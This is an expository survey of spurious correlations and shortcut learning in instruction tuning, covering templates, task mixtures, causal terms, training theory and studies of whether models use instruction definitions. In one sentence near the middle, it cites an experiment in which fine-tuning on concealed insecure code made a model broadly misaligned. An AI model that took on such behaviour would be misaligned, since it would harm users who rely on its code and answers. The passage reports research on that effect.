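# Spurious correlations in instruction tuning on mixed tasks, and whether causal methods remove them

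## Instruction tuning on mixed tasks and the causal terms needed to analyse it

Instruction tuning further trains a pretrained language model on tasks written as natural-language instructions with target answers. A pretrained model has only learned to continue text. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021), a pretrained model asked to translate "The dog runs" into French responded with "The dog runs after the cat". After instruction tuning, a model should be able to carry out a task from its description alone, even if it never trained on that task.

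The training data mostly come from older datasets, which different people collected for different purposes. In such data, a feature of the text can correlate with the right answer without helping to determine it. That association is a spurious correlation, and a learned rule that relies on it is a shortcut. Studying shortcuts requires knowing exactly what the model trains on and having terms to describe how an association arose.

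### From a labelled dataset to instructions

A labelled dataset is a table. In a film-review dataset, each row holds the text of a review and a number, 0 for negative or 1 for positive. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021) used pairs of templates to turn such rows into instructions. The input template is fixed wording with gaps for the row's fields. The target template produces the text the model should output, usually by using the number to pick from a list of answer choices.

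The two rows below are made up but use templates from that work. The second task is entailment, also called natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis).

| | Sentiment | Entailment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row | Text: "A slow start, then two hours of pure delight." | Premise: "Marta sold her car in May." Hypothesis: "Marta once owned a car." |
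| Stored label | 1 | 0 |
| Input template | {text} What is the sentiment expressed in this text? | If {premise} is true, is it also true that {hypothesis}? |
| Answer choices | negative (0), positive (1) | yes (0), maybe (1), no (2) |
| Finished input | A slow start, then two hours of pure delight. What is the sentiment expressed in this text? | If "Marta sold her car in May" is true, is it also true that "Marta once owned a car"? |
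| Target text | positive | yes |

The target depends on both the template and the row. With the question "Did the reviewer enjoy the movie?", the same film review has the target "Yes". For Amazon product reviews, Webson and colleagues' templates include one that asks whether the review is positive and another that asks whether it is negative, so "Yes" is the target for positive reviews under the first template and for negative reviews under the second.

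Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates by hand for each dataset. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for example by asking for a film review instead of a judgement on one. For classification tasks, they also added a suffix made up of the word OPTIONS and the allowed answers. They did this because a model may split its probability among many ways of saying yes, so comparing only the probabilities of "yes" and "no" can misleadingly favour "no". The suffix puts the label space, the set of answers a task allows, into the input.

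Label spaces can differ even when the question is the same. In Wei and colleagues' collection, the entailment datasets ANLI and RTE both use the question of whether "we can conclude" the hypothesis from a paragraph. The options are "Yes", "No" and "It's impossible to say" in ANLI, but only "yes" and "no" in RTE. In the RTE example they print, the paragraph neither supports nor contradicts the hypothesis, and the target is "no". With ANLI's options, the correct answer for the same pair would be "It's impossible to say".

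The dataset includes its templates, so a researcher can vary the fixed wording and the inserted content separately. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) relies on this when it uses part of a later FLAN collection as a test bed.

### Pooling the datasets

The task mixture is the pooled training set. Webson and colleagues combined and shuffled the examples from all their training datasets, which amounts to sampling each dataset in proportion to its size. Dataset sizes differed by a factor of about a hundred, so to keep the largest from dominating, they treated any dataset with over 500,000 examples as having 500,000 divided by its number of templates for sampling.

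Wei and colleagues capped much lower. They took at most 30,000 examples from each dataset, and examples beyond the first 3,000 added nothing to its sampling weight. If dataset $d$ has $n_d$ training examples, its share of the draws is

$$p_d = \frac{\min(n_d,\,3000)}{\sum_j \min(n_j,\,3000)}.$$

The smallest entailment dataset in their collection, CB, has 200 training examples, and several others reach the limit of 30,000. Without the second cap, the model would train on examples from one of these large datasets 150 times as often as on examples from CB, and the cap reduces this to 15 times. The choice of caps therefore partly determines how often a given phrase appears next to a given answer.

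### What the training loss rewards

Write $x$ for the whole finished input and $y$ for the target text, with tokens (words or pieces of words) $y_1, \dots, y_T$. Training lowers

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. This is ordinary maximum likelihood. For a one-token target such as "positive", a model that gives it probability 0.5 pays a loss of 0.69, and a model that gives it 0.9 pays 0.11. Only the target counts: Webson and colleagues never trained their model to generate the input. The same division survives in quite different architectures. The models in *SwaFlow* (2026) learn from a corrupted response, but the prompt stays clean and outside the loss.

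The $x$ in the formula includes the review, the wording of the template and the list of options if there is one. The loss depends on the probability the model assigns to the target given all of $x$, and it has no term for which part of $x$ made the target probable.

### New datasets and held-out tasks

A claim that an instruction-tuned model generalises can mean that it handles a new dataset for a known task or, which is harder, a held-out task with no examples in the training mixture. *A Unified Causal View of Instruction Tuning* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests both. Its model was trained on sentiment analysis with the IMDB and Yelp reviews, then tested on SST-2, a third sentiment dataset, and on entailment, a task left out of training.

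The boundaries between tasks are partly a matter of judgement. Wei and colleagues sorted their datasets into twelve clusters and counted a dataset as unseen only if the model had trained on nothing from any cluster the dataset belonged to, so they tuned a separate model for each cluster they tested. When they tested entailment, they also dropped paraphrase detection from training, since two sentences that paraphrase each other imply each other. Webson and colleagues held out four tasks, including sentence completion, which they thought might be too close to entailment to train on. They call their grouping of tasks an imperfect heuristic.

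Some instruction-tuned models have no such task boundaries, so "held-out task" has no clear meaning for them. *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (Kung and Peng, 2023) puts InstructGPT and Alpaca in this group. Their developers trained both models on varied user-style instructions and tested them on more instructions of the same kind.

### The instruction datasets, then and now

Wei and colleagues at Google Research tuned FLAN, a 137-billion-parameter model, on 62 datasets. Without any worked examples in the prompt, it beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. To check whether the instructions themselves mattered, they compared FLAN with a model tuned on bare inputs and outputs. Averaged over four held-out clusters, FLAN scored 55.2 and the other model scored 37.3. This comparison favours FLAN a little, because the other model first saw instructions at test. A fairer comparison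 is with a model that had a short tag naming the task and dataset both in training and at test, which scored 47.0. Adding more datasets per cluster improved performance, but adding more templates per dataset made almost no difference.

Webson and colleagues' model, T0, has 11 billion parameters. Its templates come from a public pool that held 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets, contributed by 36 people at 24 institutions. T0 matched or exceeded GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets.

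*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) then greatly increased the number of tasks, to more than 1,600. Later work often calls this collection NatInst-V2. Its English part has 876 tasks, and the usual split, which *Differentiable Instruction Optimization for Cross-Task Generalization* (2023) follows, keeps 119 of these for testing. Its instructions are longer than template questions and consist of a written definition of the task, correct and incorrect examples, and explanations. The FLAN 2022 collection, or FlanV2, is a large compilation of classical language-processing tasks that succeeded the original FLAN mixture.

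These data are still used, but now alongside other data. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented recipe for post-training (the training that follows pretraining), uses 939,344 prompts in its supervised stage, of which 89,982, just under 10%, come from FlanV2. In *Olmo 3* (2025), FLAN data make up about 4% of the supervised prompts for the non-reasoning model and 5% of the 100 billion tokens used in midtraining, a late stage of pretraining on more carefully chosen text. The Olmo team kept FLAN because, in trials on the previous model, adding it to a base mixture of 100,000 examples raised the average over eight benchmarks from 29.0 to 30.3. The score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, rose from 29.5 to 35.0, while a coding score fell slightly.

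Other developers have since reused the data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports a midtraining mixture of 150 billion tokens that is 4.3% FLAN, and *SwaFlow*, from November 2026, uses Olmo 3's supervised mixture unchanged. Findings about FLAN-style data are therefore relevant to current open models. But those models now train mostly on chat, code, mathematics and other material, so an effect that is strong in a pure FLAN mixture could be weaker in them.

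### Causal terms

A task mixture is a set of texts paired with answers. Causal terms, which draw heavily on the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, describe the process that produced those pairs.

A **structural causal model** is a set of equations, one for each variable, with a graph that has an arrow from each variable to every variable whose equation it enters. Suppose that a reviewer has a topic and a sentiment in mind and then writes:

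```
topic → text ← sentiment
```

The equation for the text is text := f(topic, sentiment, noise), where the noise stands for everything the model leaves out. Chen and colleagues explain that ":=" marks a process that generates the left-hand side, whereas an ordinary equals sign would only state that two quantities are equal. Changing the reviewer's sentiment therefore changes the text, but editing the text afterwards does not change the reviewer's sentiment.

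A **confounder** is a common cause of two variables:

```
topic ← website → sentiment
```

Suppose half the reviews in a mixture come from a pizza lovers' forum, where 80% of reviews are about food and 90% are positive (the pizza detail comes from Chen and colleagues). The other half come from a complaints board, where 20% are about food and 30% are positive. Within each website, topic and sentiment are independent. In the pooled data, 78% of food reviews are positive, but only 42% of the others are. Neither topic nor sentiment influences the other, and the whole difference comes from the website.

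A **collider** is a variable on a path into which two arrows of that path point:

```
topic → kept in the dataset ← sentiment
```

Now suppose that a review's topic (food or something else) and sentiment (positive or negative) are independent, each with even odds, and that an editor keeps only reviews that are about food, positive, or both. This removes the negative reviews about other topics. Among the kept reviews, half of those about food are positive, but all of the others are, so the selection has created an association between topic and sentiment. Being kept is a collider here because it depends on both. Looking only at cases with one value of a confounder removes the association it produces, while looking only at cases with one value of a collider can create one. A dataset with a rule for which examples to include is already restricted in this second way before training.

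A **backdoor path** from one variable to another is a path that starts with an arrow pointing into the first:

```
topic ← website → kind of writer → sentiment
```

Such a path can carry an association between topic and sentiment even if topic has no effect on sentiment. Holding either the website or the kind of writer fixed blocks this path. A path through a collider is blocked as long as neither the collider nor anything it influences is held fixed.

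An **intervention** sets a variable by an outside choice, so that its usual causes no longer influence it. In the two-website mixture, imagine that someone flips a coin for each review and rewrites it to be about food or about something else, leaving the opinion alone. The arrow into topic disappears:

```
topic     website → sentiment
```

The notation for this is do(topic = food). Since the website blocks the only backdoor path, one can compute the result from the original data by averaging over websites:

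$$P(\text{positive} \mid do(\text{food})) = \sum_w P(\text{positive} \mid \text{food}, w)\,P(w) = 0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.6.$$

The figure for do(other topic) is also 0.6, so the gap between 78% and 42% disappears. The training loss uses conditional probabilities, those of an answer given an input as it occurs in the mixture. Calculating the probabilities under do() from these by averaging requires knowing which website each review came from. If nobody recorded that, the averaging is impossible, and the direct way to find the probabilities under do() is to rewrite the reviews and observe the result.

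## What makes a cue a shortcut, and why training picks it up

In the two-website mixture, being about food predicts a positive review, yet rewriting a review to be about food would leave its opinion unchanged. A correlation is spurious when both of these things hold. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, calls this "informativeness despite counterfactual invariance". Write $F$ for a feature of the text, $Y$ for the label, and $Y(f)$ for the label a text would have if someone changed $F$ to $f$ and nothing else. The conditions are

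$$P(Y \mid F=f) \neq P(Y)\ \text{ for some } f, \qquad Y(f) = Y(f')\ \text{ for every text and all } f, f'.$$

Eisenstein illustrates spurious correlations with a small grammar that generates sentences such as "the pizza was amazing". It produces positive pizza sentences and negative sushi sentences with probability $(1+\alpha)/4$ each, and the opposite pairings with probability $(1-\alpha)/4$ each. If $\alpha$ is 0.8, then 90% of pizza sentences are positive. Only the verb phrase and the adjective determine the sentiment, so replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never changes it. Among other reviewers $\alpha$ could be negative, and a model that had learned to treat "pizza" as a sign of positive sentiment would then be wrong most of the time.

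The word "delicious" also predicts a positive label, but it is part of what makes the sentence positive, so it fails the invariance condition. A feature can also matter without predicting anything by itself. Suppose half the positive sentences and half the negative ones contain a negation ("wasn't disappointing", "wasn't great"). Then neither the negation nor the adjective alone predicts the sentiment, although changing either one reverses it. Counting which words accompany which labels therefore can't identify the spurious correlations, and Eisenstein concludes that identifying them takes knowledge of the task.

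*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) offers a definition without causal terms. It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. In training, the spurious part carries information about the target that the core part lacks, and in deployment it carries none. This definition differs from Eisenstein's causal one on correlations that are stable but not causal. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and light at night. The phase of the moon drives both, so changing the tide would not brighten the night, but the tide remains a useful predictor. The causal definition counts this correlation as spurious, and the deployment definition does not. The causal definition suits task mixtures better because nobody knows in advance where people will use the model. But a cue it counts as spurious may still work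 on a particular new dataset.

### Four ways to answer without doing the task

A model can get training examples right by using the label space, the template, incidental content or its memory of the examples. These approaches fail under different changes, so they need different tests.

| What the model uses | Example of a rule | Where the rule still works | What exposes it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
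| Label space | Choose one of the listed answers and ignore the question | Partly, wherever the answers are the same | Keep the answers and change the question |
| Template wording or grammar | A sentence beginning "If ... is true" calls for yes, maybe or no | New texts in the same template | Reword the template but keep its meaning, or keep its form and change its meaning |
| Incidental content | Pizza means positive | New reviews from the same source | Reverse the correlation |
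| Memorised examples | This exact review is positive | Only the training examples | Any new review |

Memorising is not a shortcut in the sense used so far, because it uses no feature that examples share. But it can hide a shortcut. A model that uses "pizza" to predict the label of most reviews and memorises the exceptions has perfect training accuracy, so there are no training errors to reveal the shortcut.

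### When the template and the allowed answers are legitimate cues

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, use two probabilities to decide the harder cases. A feature's probability of necessity is the chance that replacing it would change an example's label. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding it to an example with a different label would produce the label in question. The name "Spielberg" in a film review scores low on both, so a model should ignore it. The word "not" often scores high on necessity but low on sufficiency, because its effect depends on the rest of the sentence, so a model has to use it together with other words.

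(Joshi and colleagues call both features spurious, because they define spuriousness as one minus the probability of sufficiency. They admit that this is strict enough to make arguably every feature in language spurious. Under Eisenstein's definition "not" isn't spurious.)

Like the word "not", a template that truly identifies the task is necessary but not sufficient for determining the answer. Changing the question can reverse the target, as it does in the Amazon templates, but the answer also depends on the review.

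The allowed answers are part of the task too, since the same entailment pair can have one correct answer with RTE's options and another with ANLI's. Using the options is a shortcut only if the model relies on them instead of reading the question or the text.

A template becomes a spurious cue if, for example, "Did the reviewer enjoy the movie?" is used mostly with positive reviews, so that the question alone predicts "Yes". A subtler problem arises when the model recognises a template by its form instead of its meaning. If each task has only one template, no training example separates the two. The model may then misread a new task that uses the same grammar to ask a different question.

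The distinction also affects testing. When a cue is irrelevant, a researcher can change it and check that the prediction stays the same. Changing a necessary cue should often change the prediction, so the researcher has to keep the cue and vary the rest, which can introduce new difficulties. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with word overlap, a cue for entailment. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model, on the entailment dataset MNLI and tested it on pairs with high overlap but no entailment. It got 93.6% of such pairs right in MNLI's development set but only 56.2% in HANS, a set designed to expose the shortcut. HANS also requires understanding constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as some passives, so the shortcut doesn't explain all of the difference.

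Some shortcuts don't fit the definition. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) studies a graph-search task in which the model uses relevant features in the wrong way. The shortcut absorbs the supervision the model needs to learn the real task, so the model fails even on examples like those in training.

### What the template alone is worth

Take a mixture with equal shares of sentiment (2 labels), entailment (3) and topic classification (4). The labels are balanced within each task, each task has one template, and no two tasks share an answer. The best constant guess is one of the sentiment labels, which is right for half of a third of the examples, or 16.7%. A model that identifies the task from the template and then guesses among its answers has accuracy

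$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{3}+\tfrac{1}{4}\right) = \tfrac{13}{36} \approx 36.1\%.$$

This model has more than doubled its accuracy without reading any of the texts.

If every answer is one token, a model that predicts using only how common each answer is in the mixture has an average training loss of 2.16. Using the template as well reduces the loss to 1.06. Even if the texts determine the answers completely, so that the loss could reach zero, the template accounts for just over half of the possible reduction.

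The template determines which answers are possible, so the correlation between them is not spurious. But an overall accuracy of 36% might be mistaken for early signs of understanding. Finding out whether the model uses the texts requires comparing its score on each task with that task's constant-answer baseline, which is 50%, 33.3% or 25%.

### Pizza against praise

Now take 500 positive and 500 negative reviews, with pizza in 450 of the positive ones and 50 of the negative ones. Words of praise appear in 85% of positive reviews and 15% of negative ones, independently of pizza once the label is known. The expected counts are:

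| Cues in the review | Positive | Negative | Best prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pizza and praise | 382.5 | 7.5 | Positive |
| Pizza, no praise | 67.5 | 42.5 | Positive |
| Praise, no pizza | 42.5 | 67.5 | Negative |
| Neither | 7.5 | 382.5 | Negative |

The best prediction follows pizza in every row. This pizza rule is right 90% of the time, while a rule that follows praise is right 85% of the time. In a reversed test, where pizza appears in 50 positive and 450 negative reviews, the pizza rule scores 10% and the praise rule still scores 85%. A model that always gave the same answer would score 50%, so a score of 10% is a sign that a model relies on pizza, not just that it reads poorly.

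Even among reviews that mention pizza, those with praise are more likely to be positive (98%) than those without it (61%). A model trained on these data can therefore represent praise and respond to it, yet follow pizza whenever the two conflict. Evidence that a model uses the intended cue therefore doesn't rule out that it also relies on a shortcut.

### Why gradient training learns some cues first

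A model that had only those two cues would do best on the training data by relying on the pizza cue. But a whole review usually makes its sentiment clear, so a model that reads it well gains nothing from the topic. Training can still produce a shortcut, because models learn some cues sooner than others.

Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, show how this starts in a one-layer attention model that labels texts $+1$ or $-1$. The model represents each token $s$ by a vector, its embedding, and reads the answer off along a fixed direction $v$. Starting from random embeddings, the first gradient step moves the embedding by approximately

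$$\frac{\eta}{2}\,\alpha_s v, \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{(\text{uses of } s \text{ in positive texts}) - (\text{uses in negative texts})}{\text{number of tokens in the data}},$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. Suppose that "pizza" occurs once in each review that mentions it, which gives a difference of 400. Suppose also that each review with praise contains one of ten equally common words. Together these words have a difference of 350, but each has only 35. The first step then moves "pizza" about eleven times as far as any one word of praise.

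On IMDB and Yelp reviews, the embeddings still reflected these frequencies after full training, in both one-layer and two-layer models. Wu and colleagues point out that their theory covers token frequencies but not how a model learns the structure between tokens. It therefore doesn't explain how a model learns negation.

A more general account uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how much a gradient step on one example changes a network's output on another. Its eigenfunctions are patterns of output that a very wide network learns separately. With a squared-error loss and learning rate $\eta$, the error in pattern $i$ shrinks as $e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$ over training time $t$, so the network learns patterns with larger eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ faster.

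Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, calculate these eigenvalues for linear networks. Their data form clusters, and cluster $k$ has a share $\pi_k$ of the examples, a mean $\mu_k$ and a variance $\sigma_k^2$. Examples that follow the shortcut make up the large clusters, and exceptions make up the small ones. If the means are perpendicular to each other, the eigenvalue of the feature that points towards cluster $k$, and the size of that feature's weight in the fully trained network, are

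$$\lambda_k = s + \pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2, \qquad |w_k| = \frac{\pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert}{s + \pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2}, \qquad s = \sum_j \pi_j\sigma_j^2.$$

If one cluster holds 45% of the data and another holds 5%, both with means of length 1, and the average variance $s$ is 0.01, the eigenvalues are 0.46 and 0.06. When training has removed 90% of the error for the large cluster's feature, it has removed only 26% for the small cluster's. But the final weights are 0.98 and 0.83, so the small cluster nearly catches up. If $s$ is 0.5, the final weights are 0.47 and 0.09, and the small cluster stays far behind. In this model, then, the large cluster's lasting advantage comes from the variation within clusters, not from being learned faster.

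Earlier work attributed shortcut learning to the cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the margin between the right answer and the wrong one grows. Lim and colleagues examined a method that penalises large outputs. As the penalty grows, the decision boundary approaches the one that squared error produces, which still favours the large clusters. So the preference for large margins can't be the only cause.

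Lim and colleagues also tested their account on photographs with ResNet-18, a pretrained image network. In one dataset, 95% of waterbirds appear in front of water. The shortcut labels that the network followed were less accurate than the true labels but more "available", meaning closer to the top eigenfunctions. Because Lim and colleagues found these labels by inspecting the network's predictions, the result shows that the network learned something easy, but not that availability can predict a shortcut in advance. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) also proves, for a different data model, that NTK training learns the spurious feature faster at first.

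In the balanced negation in Eisenstein's grammar, sentiment depends on whether the verb phrase and the adjective agree. This is an exclusive or (XOR) function, which a linear network can't represent. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies it in a two-layer nonlinear network. Two features determine the label perfectly, and a third matches the label except in a fraction $\lambda$ of examples. The third feature adds no information to the other two, so the deployment definition would not count it as spurious, but the network still relies on it.

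Training first increases the weights on the third feature, because it correlates with the label by itself. The network soon predicts most examples confidently, so they contribute little to the gradient and little signal remains for learning XOR. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if the exceptions are rare enough, accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and 0% on exceptions, even with about as much data as the network would need to learn XOR without the shortcut. When exceptions are more common, their simulations show XOR overtaking the shortcut, but some neurons still encode the shortcut. A model can therefore perform well on the exceptions and still retain the spurious feature.

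Batch size may also affect whether a model learns a shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) concludes that gradient descent on the full dataset favours shortcuts and that the noise of small batches favours core features. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's result, training in batches favours the shortcut, but their proof requires very large batches, so the two results don't directly conflict.

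### How far this carries to language models

Lim and colleagues' proofs cover linear networks and Gaussian clusters, and their experiments use images. A pretrained language model already has features for sentiment, topic and much else, so fine-tuning doesn't start from the random weights that most of this theory assumes.

Language models learn arbitrary associations easily. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, fine-tuned five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on facts about fictitious people. For a fifth of the people, the data also paired each fact with a second one. Some pairs made sense, such as living in Paris and speaking French, and others were arbitrary, such as a country and a programming language. They tested whether the models would infer the second fact for the other people.

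With sensible pairs, the model nearly always ranked the expected answer first (average rank 0.00 to 0.13, where 0 is first). With arbitrary pairs, the average rank was usually below 2, much better than the 4.5 expected from ordering ten candidates at random. The exceptions include Qwen-2-7B, which did no better than chance when the researchers matched cities with the wrong languages. Training on four people per pair could be enough. Huang and colleagues trace this learning to gradient descent's bias toward simple weight matrices in a one-layer transformer, which is the same whether or not the link is causal. Prior knowledge probably explains why the sensible pairs were easier.

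Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, give a theory of fine-tuning itself. They divide each example's gradient into a task part and a part for a spurious factor, such as a persona that all the training texts share. They assume that:

- the spurious part points in the same direction in every example;
- the task is varied, so its average gradient spreads over $r$ directions;
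- the spurious part is much larger, because the pretrained model did not expect the factor to accompany the task, and surprising text produces large gradients.

Under these assumptions, the strongest direction in the weight update is close to the spurious one. Their measure of how closely the two match has a maximum of 1. With a large dataset, it is at least about $1 - 2/(\rho\sqrt{r})$, where $\rho$ is the size of the spurious gradient relative to the task's. This lower bound is 0.9 for $\rho = 5$ and $r = 16$, but 0 for $\rho = 1$ and $r = 4$, where the theorem guarantees nothing. To support the assumption about surprise, they cite an experiment by Betley and colleagues. Fine-tuning on insecure code written as if to conceal malicious intent made a model misaligned on unrelated questions, but fine-tuning on the same code in an educational setting did not.

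This agrees with the linear analysis in that a consistent cue has an advantage over a varied task. But Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, found the shortcut in the weakest components of the weight update. They fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models on four classification benchmarks and then deleted those components. On CivilComments, this shrank the performance gap due to the shortcut by up to five times and lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. One possible explanation is that a persona runs through every training text, whereas a classification shortcut competes with a task that the model also learns. The components of a weight update are also not the eigenfunctions of the NTK. The idea that shortcuts are the top components therefore doesn't always hold for language models.

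*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared training data with 10% and 90% spurious correlation on mathematics, instruction-following and question-answering tasks. Models often did worse at 90%, but not always.

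## Learning which answers are allowed instead of what the instruction says

A model that knows only which answers a task allows can score well, as the mixture of three tasks showed. Kung and Peng tested how much of the benefit of instruction tuning could come from this knowledge. They tuned a 770-million-parameter version of T5, a pretrained text-to-text model, on NatInst-V2 and tested it on the collection's held-out tasks. Each prompt contained a definition of the task and one or two worked examples, followed by the input.

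### Removing the meaning from the definition

Kung and Peng compared three kinds of task definition, using the same kind in training and at test. The original definitions are those in the dataset. The simplified definitions list only the labels for classification tasks and are blank for most other tasks. The empty definitions are blank for every task. In one task, the model reads a story with two possible middle sentences and has to choose the one that makes the story incoherent. The simplified definition for this task is just "Label: 1. Label: 2."

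Models with simplified definitions did almost as well as models with the originals, whether they trained on 10 or 800 examples per task. This was true of both exact match, the share of classification answers identical to the reference, and ROUGE-L on generation tasks, which measures how many words an output shares with the reference in the same order. Kung and Peng found that definitions helped only because their label lists supply the allowed answers. When they tuned a 3-billion-parameter T0 model on its own data with simplified prompts, it scored 60.69, against 61.93 with the originals.

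The original definitions had a small advantage in ROUGE-L on classification tasks, and Kung and Peng traced part of it to a task that asks what a number in a text refers to. Most correct answers consist of the word REFERENCE and a phrase from the text. Neither model ever got such an answer exactly right, but the one with the original definition earned partial credit more often because it produced the word REFERENCE in 55% of cases, against 4% for the other. The original definition contains that word eight times and each of the other labels at most once. Kung and Peng suspect that this repetition caused the difference. If so, this part of the advantage did not come from the definition's meaning.

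They also trained models with worked examples whose answers had the right form but were wrong. With up to 50 training examples per task, this made almost no difference, and with 200, correct worked examples were slightly better. The models did use the content of the worked examples at test, where wrong ones lowered the scores of all the models, mostly on analogies such as "soda : can. water : ?".

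### What guessing achieves

Training on a single example per task raised exact match on the classification tasks from 12.78% to 43%. It also raised format correctness, the share of answers that are among the task's allowed labels, from 27% to 97%. Guessing at random among the allowed labels scores 42.65% on exact match, because many of the tasks have only two or three labels.

Dividing exact match by format correctness gives the accuracy among answers that were at least allowed:

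| Model | Allowed answers | Exact match | Accuracy among allowed answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random guessing | 100% | 42.65% | 42.65% |
| Untuned T5 | 27% | 12.78% | 47% |
| T5, 1 example per task | 97% | 43% | 44% |
| T5, 10 examples per task | 96.23% | 44.29% | 46% |
| T0 | 64.61% | 34.03% | 53% |

The accuracy in the last column did not rise when T5 learned from one example per task. The untuned model gave an allowed answer only about a quarter of the time, so its 47% may come from easier tasks. But the tuned model could have produced these figures without getting better at the tasks themselves.

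With 200 examples per task, exact match reached 52%, which is more than random guessing can explain. But models with simplified definitions improved in much the same way, so this result doesn't show that the model used the definitions. When one label is more common than the others, always giving that label also beats random guessing, so both a full check and the evaluation of causal methods need this constant-answer baseline too.

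T0 scored below random guessing because over a third of its answers were not among the allowed labels. Constrained decoding prevents such answers by permitting only tokens that can start or continue an allowed answer. Suppose the allowed answers are "yes" and "no", and the model gives "it" (as the start of "it is true") a probability of 0.5, "yes" 0.3 and "no" 0.2. Without constrained decoding, the model will start with "it", and exact match will count the answer as wrong. Constrained decoding rules out "it", so the model outputs "yes".

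Constrained decoding raised T0's score from 34.03% to 51.31%. Assuming the answers it had already given in the right format stayed the same, T0 got about 49% of the other questions right once it had to choose a label, nearly the same share as among the questions it had already answered in the right format. The T5 model trained on ten examples per task gained less, from 44.29% to 47.12%, because it already knew the format. T0 went from well behind this model to ahead of it, though neither had learned anything new. Constrained decoding keeps differences in format from being mistaken for differences in understanding, but it does not show whether a model follows an instruction.

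### From the score to the model

Kung and Peng conclude that the gains may come from superficial patterns. The score survives without the meaning of the definition, but inferring from this that the model does not use that meaning requires three premises, all of them doubtful.

It assumes that simplifying the definition removes the meaning of the task from the prompt, but the worked examples can still convey that meaning. In the story task, "Label: 1. Label: 2." gives no hint that the model should pick the incoherent sentence, but two examples with answers do. Label names can also reveal a task, so one that pairs a review with the labels "positive" and "negative" hardly needs an explanation.

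It also assumes that if a model uses some information, a model trained without it will do worse. Retraining produces a different model, which can learn to rely on the examples instead. To find out whether a given model uses its definitions, one has to change them after training. Kung and Peng did both with LLaMA-7B, a pretrained model, and Alpaca-7B, its instruction-tuned version:

| Model | Further training on NatInst-V2 | Definition at test | Classification (exact match) | Generation (ROUGE-L) |
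| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA | None | Original | 4.40 | 14.31 |
| LLaMA | Original | Original | 59.19 | 48.80 |
| LLaMA | Simplified | Simplified | 56.61 | 45.75 |
| Alpaca | None | Original | 45.08 | 44.40 |
| Alpaca | None | Simplified | 41.66 | 34.80 |
| Alpaca | Original | Original | 59.33 | 48.69 |
| Alpaca | Simplified | Simplified | 56.17 | 45.69 |

Alpaca's generation score fell 9.6 points when the definitions were simplified only at test time. When Alpaca was also trained on simplified definitions, the difference was only 3 points. Part of the larger drop may come from the unfamiliar prompt, but Alpaca clearly used the full definitions, even though a model retrained on simplified ones could mostly do without them. On classification, the two differences were about the same (3.4 and 3.2 points), so there is less evidence that Alpaca used the full definitions there.

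Finally, the argument assumes that a result for one small model holds for others. Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023), in *Did You Read the Instructions?*, removed different parts of the NatInst-V2 definitions and retrained T5 models of two sizes. These are their ROUGE-L scores on held-out classification tasks:

| Definition in training and at test | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
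| Full | 60.2 | 70.8 |
| Words in random order | 57.2 | 64.1 |
| Without explanations of the labels | 57.4 | 61.3 |
| Without any label information | 55.1 | 55.3 |
| None | 53.5 | 55.6 |

Choosing a label at random scores 53.4. With the full definition, the smaller model scored about 7 points above that and the larger one about 15. Label explanations state when each answer applies, for example that "Text one" is the answer only when the first text is simpler. Removing these explanations but keeping the list of labels lowered the larger model's score by 9.5 points, so this model was using more than the list. But model size can't be the only factor, because LLaMA-7B lost less than 3 points with simplified definitions.

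Yin and colleagues also separated tasks whose labels had appeared in training from tasks with new labels. Removing the list of labels lowered scores by 15.9 points when the labels were new but did not lower them when the labels were familiar. Removing the explanations lowered scores by 6.1 points with new labels and 13.2 with familiar ones. The researchers suggest that models need explanations to distinguish tasks that use the same labels with different meanings, which is common in a task mixture.

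### Misleading prompts

A misleading instruction is a stricter test than a missing one, because a model that follows it should do badly. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, combined entailment pairs with suitable, misleading and irrelevant templates. Without any examples, T0++, a version of T0 tuned on more datasets, was 78% accurate both with the suitable template "Are we justified in saying" the hypothesis and with the misleading template "Is that grammatically correct?" All the sentences are grammatical, so a model that answered the grammar question would always say yes and score only 52.7%. With an irrelevant remark about Middle English inflections, accuracy was still 72%.

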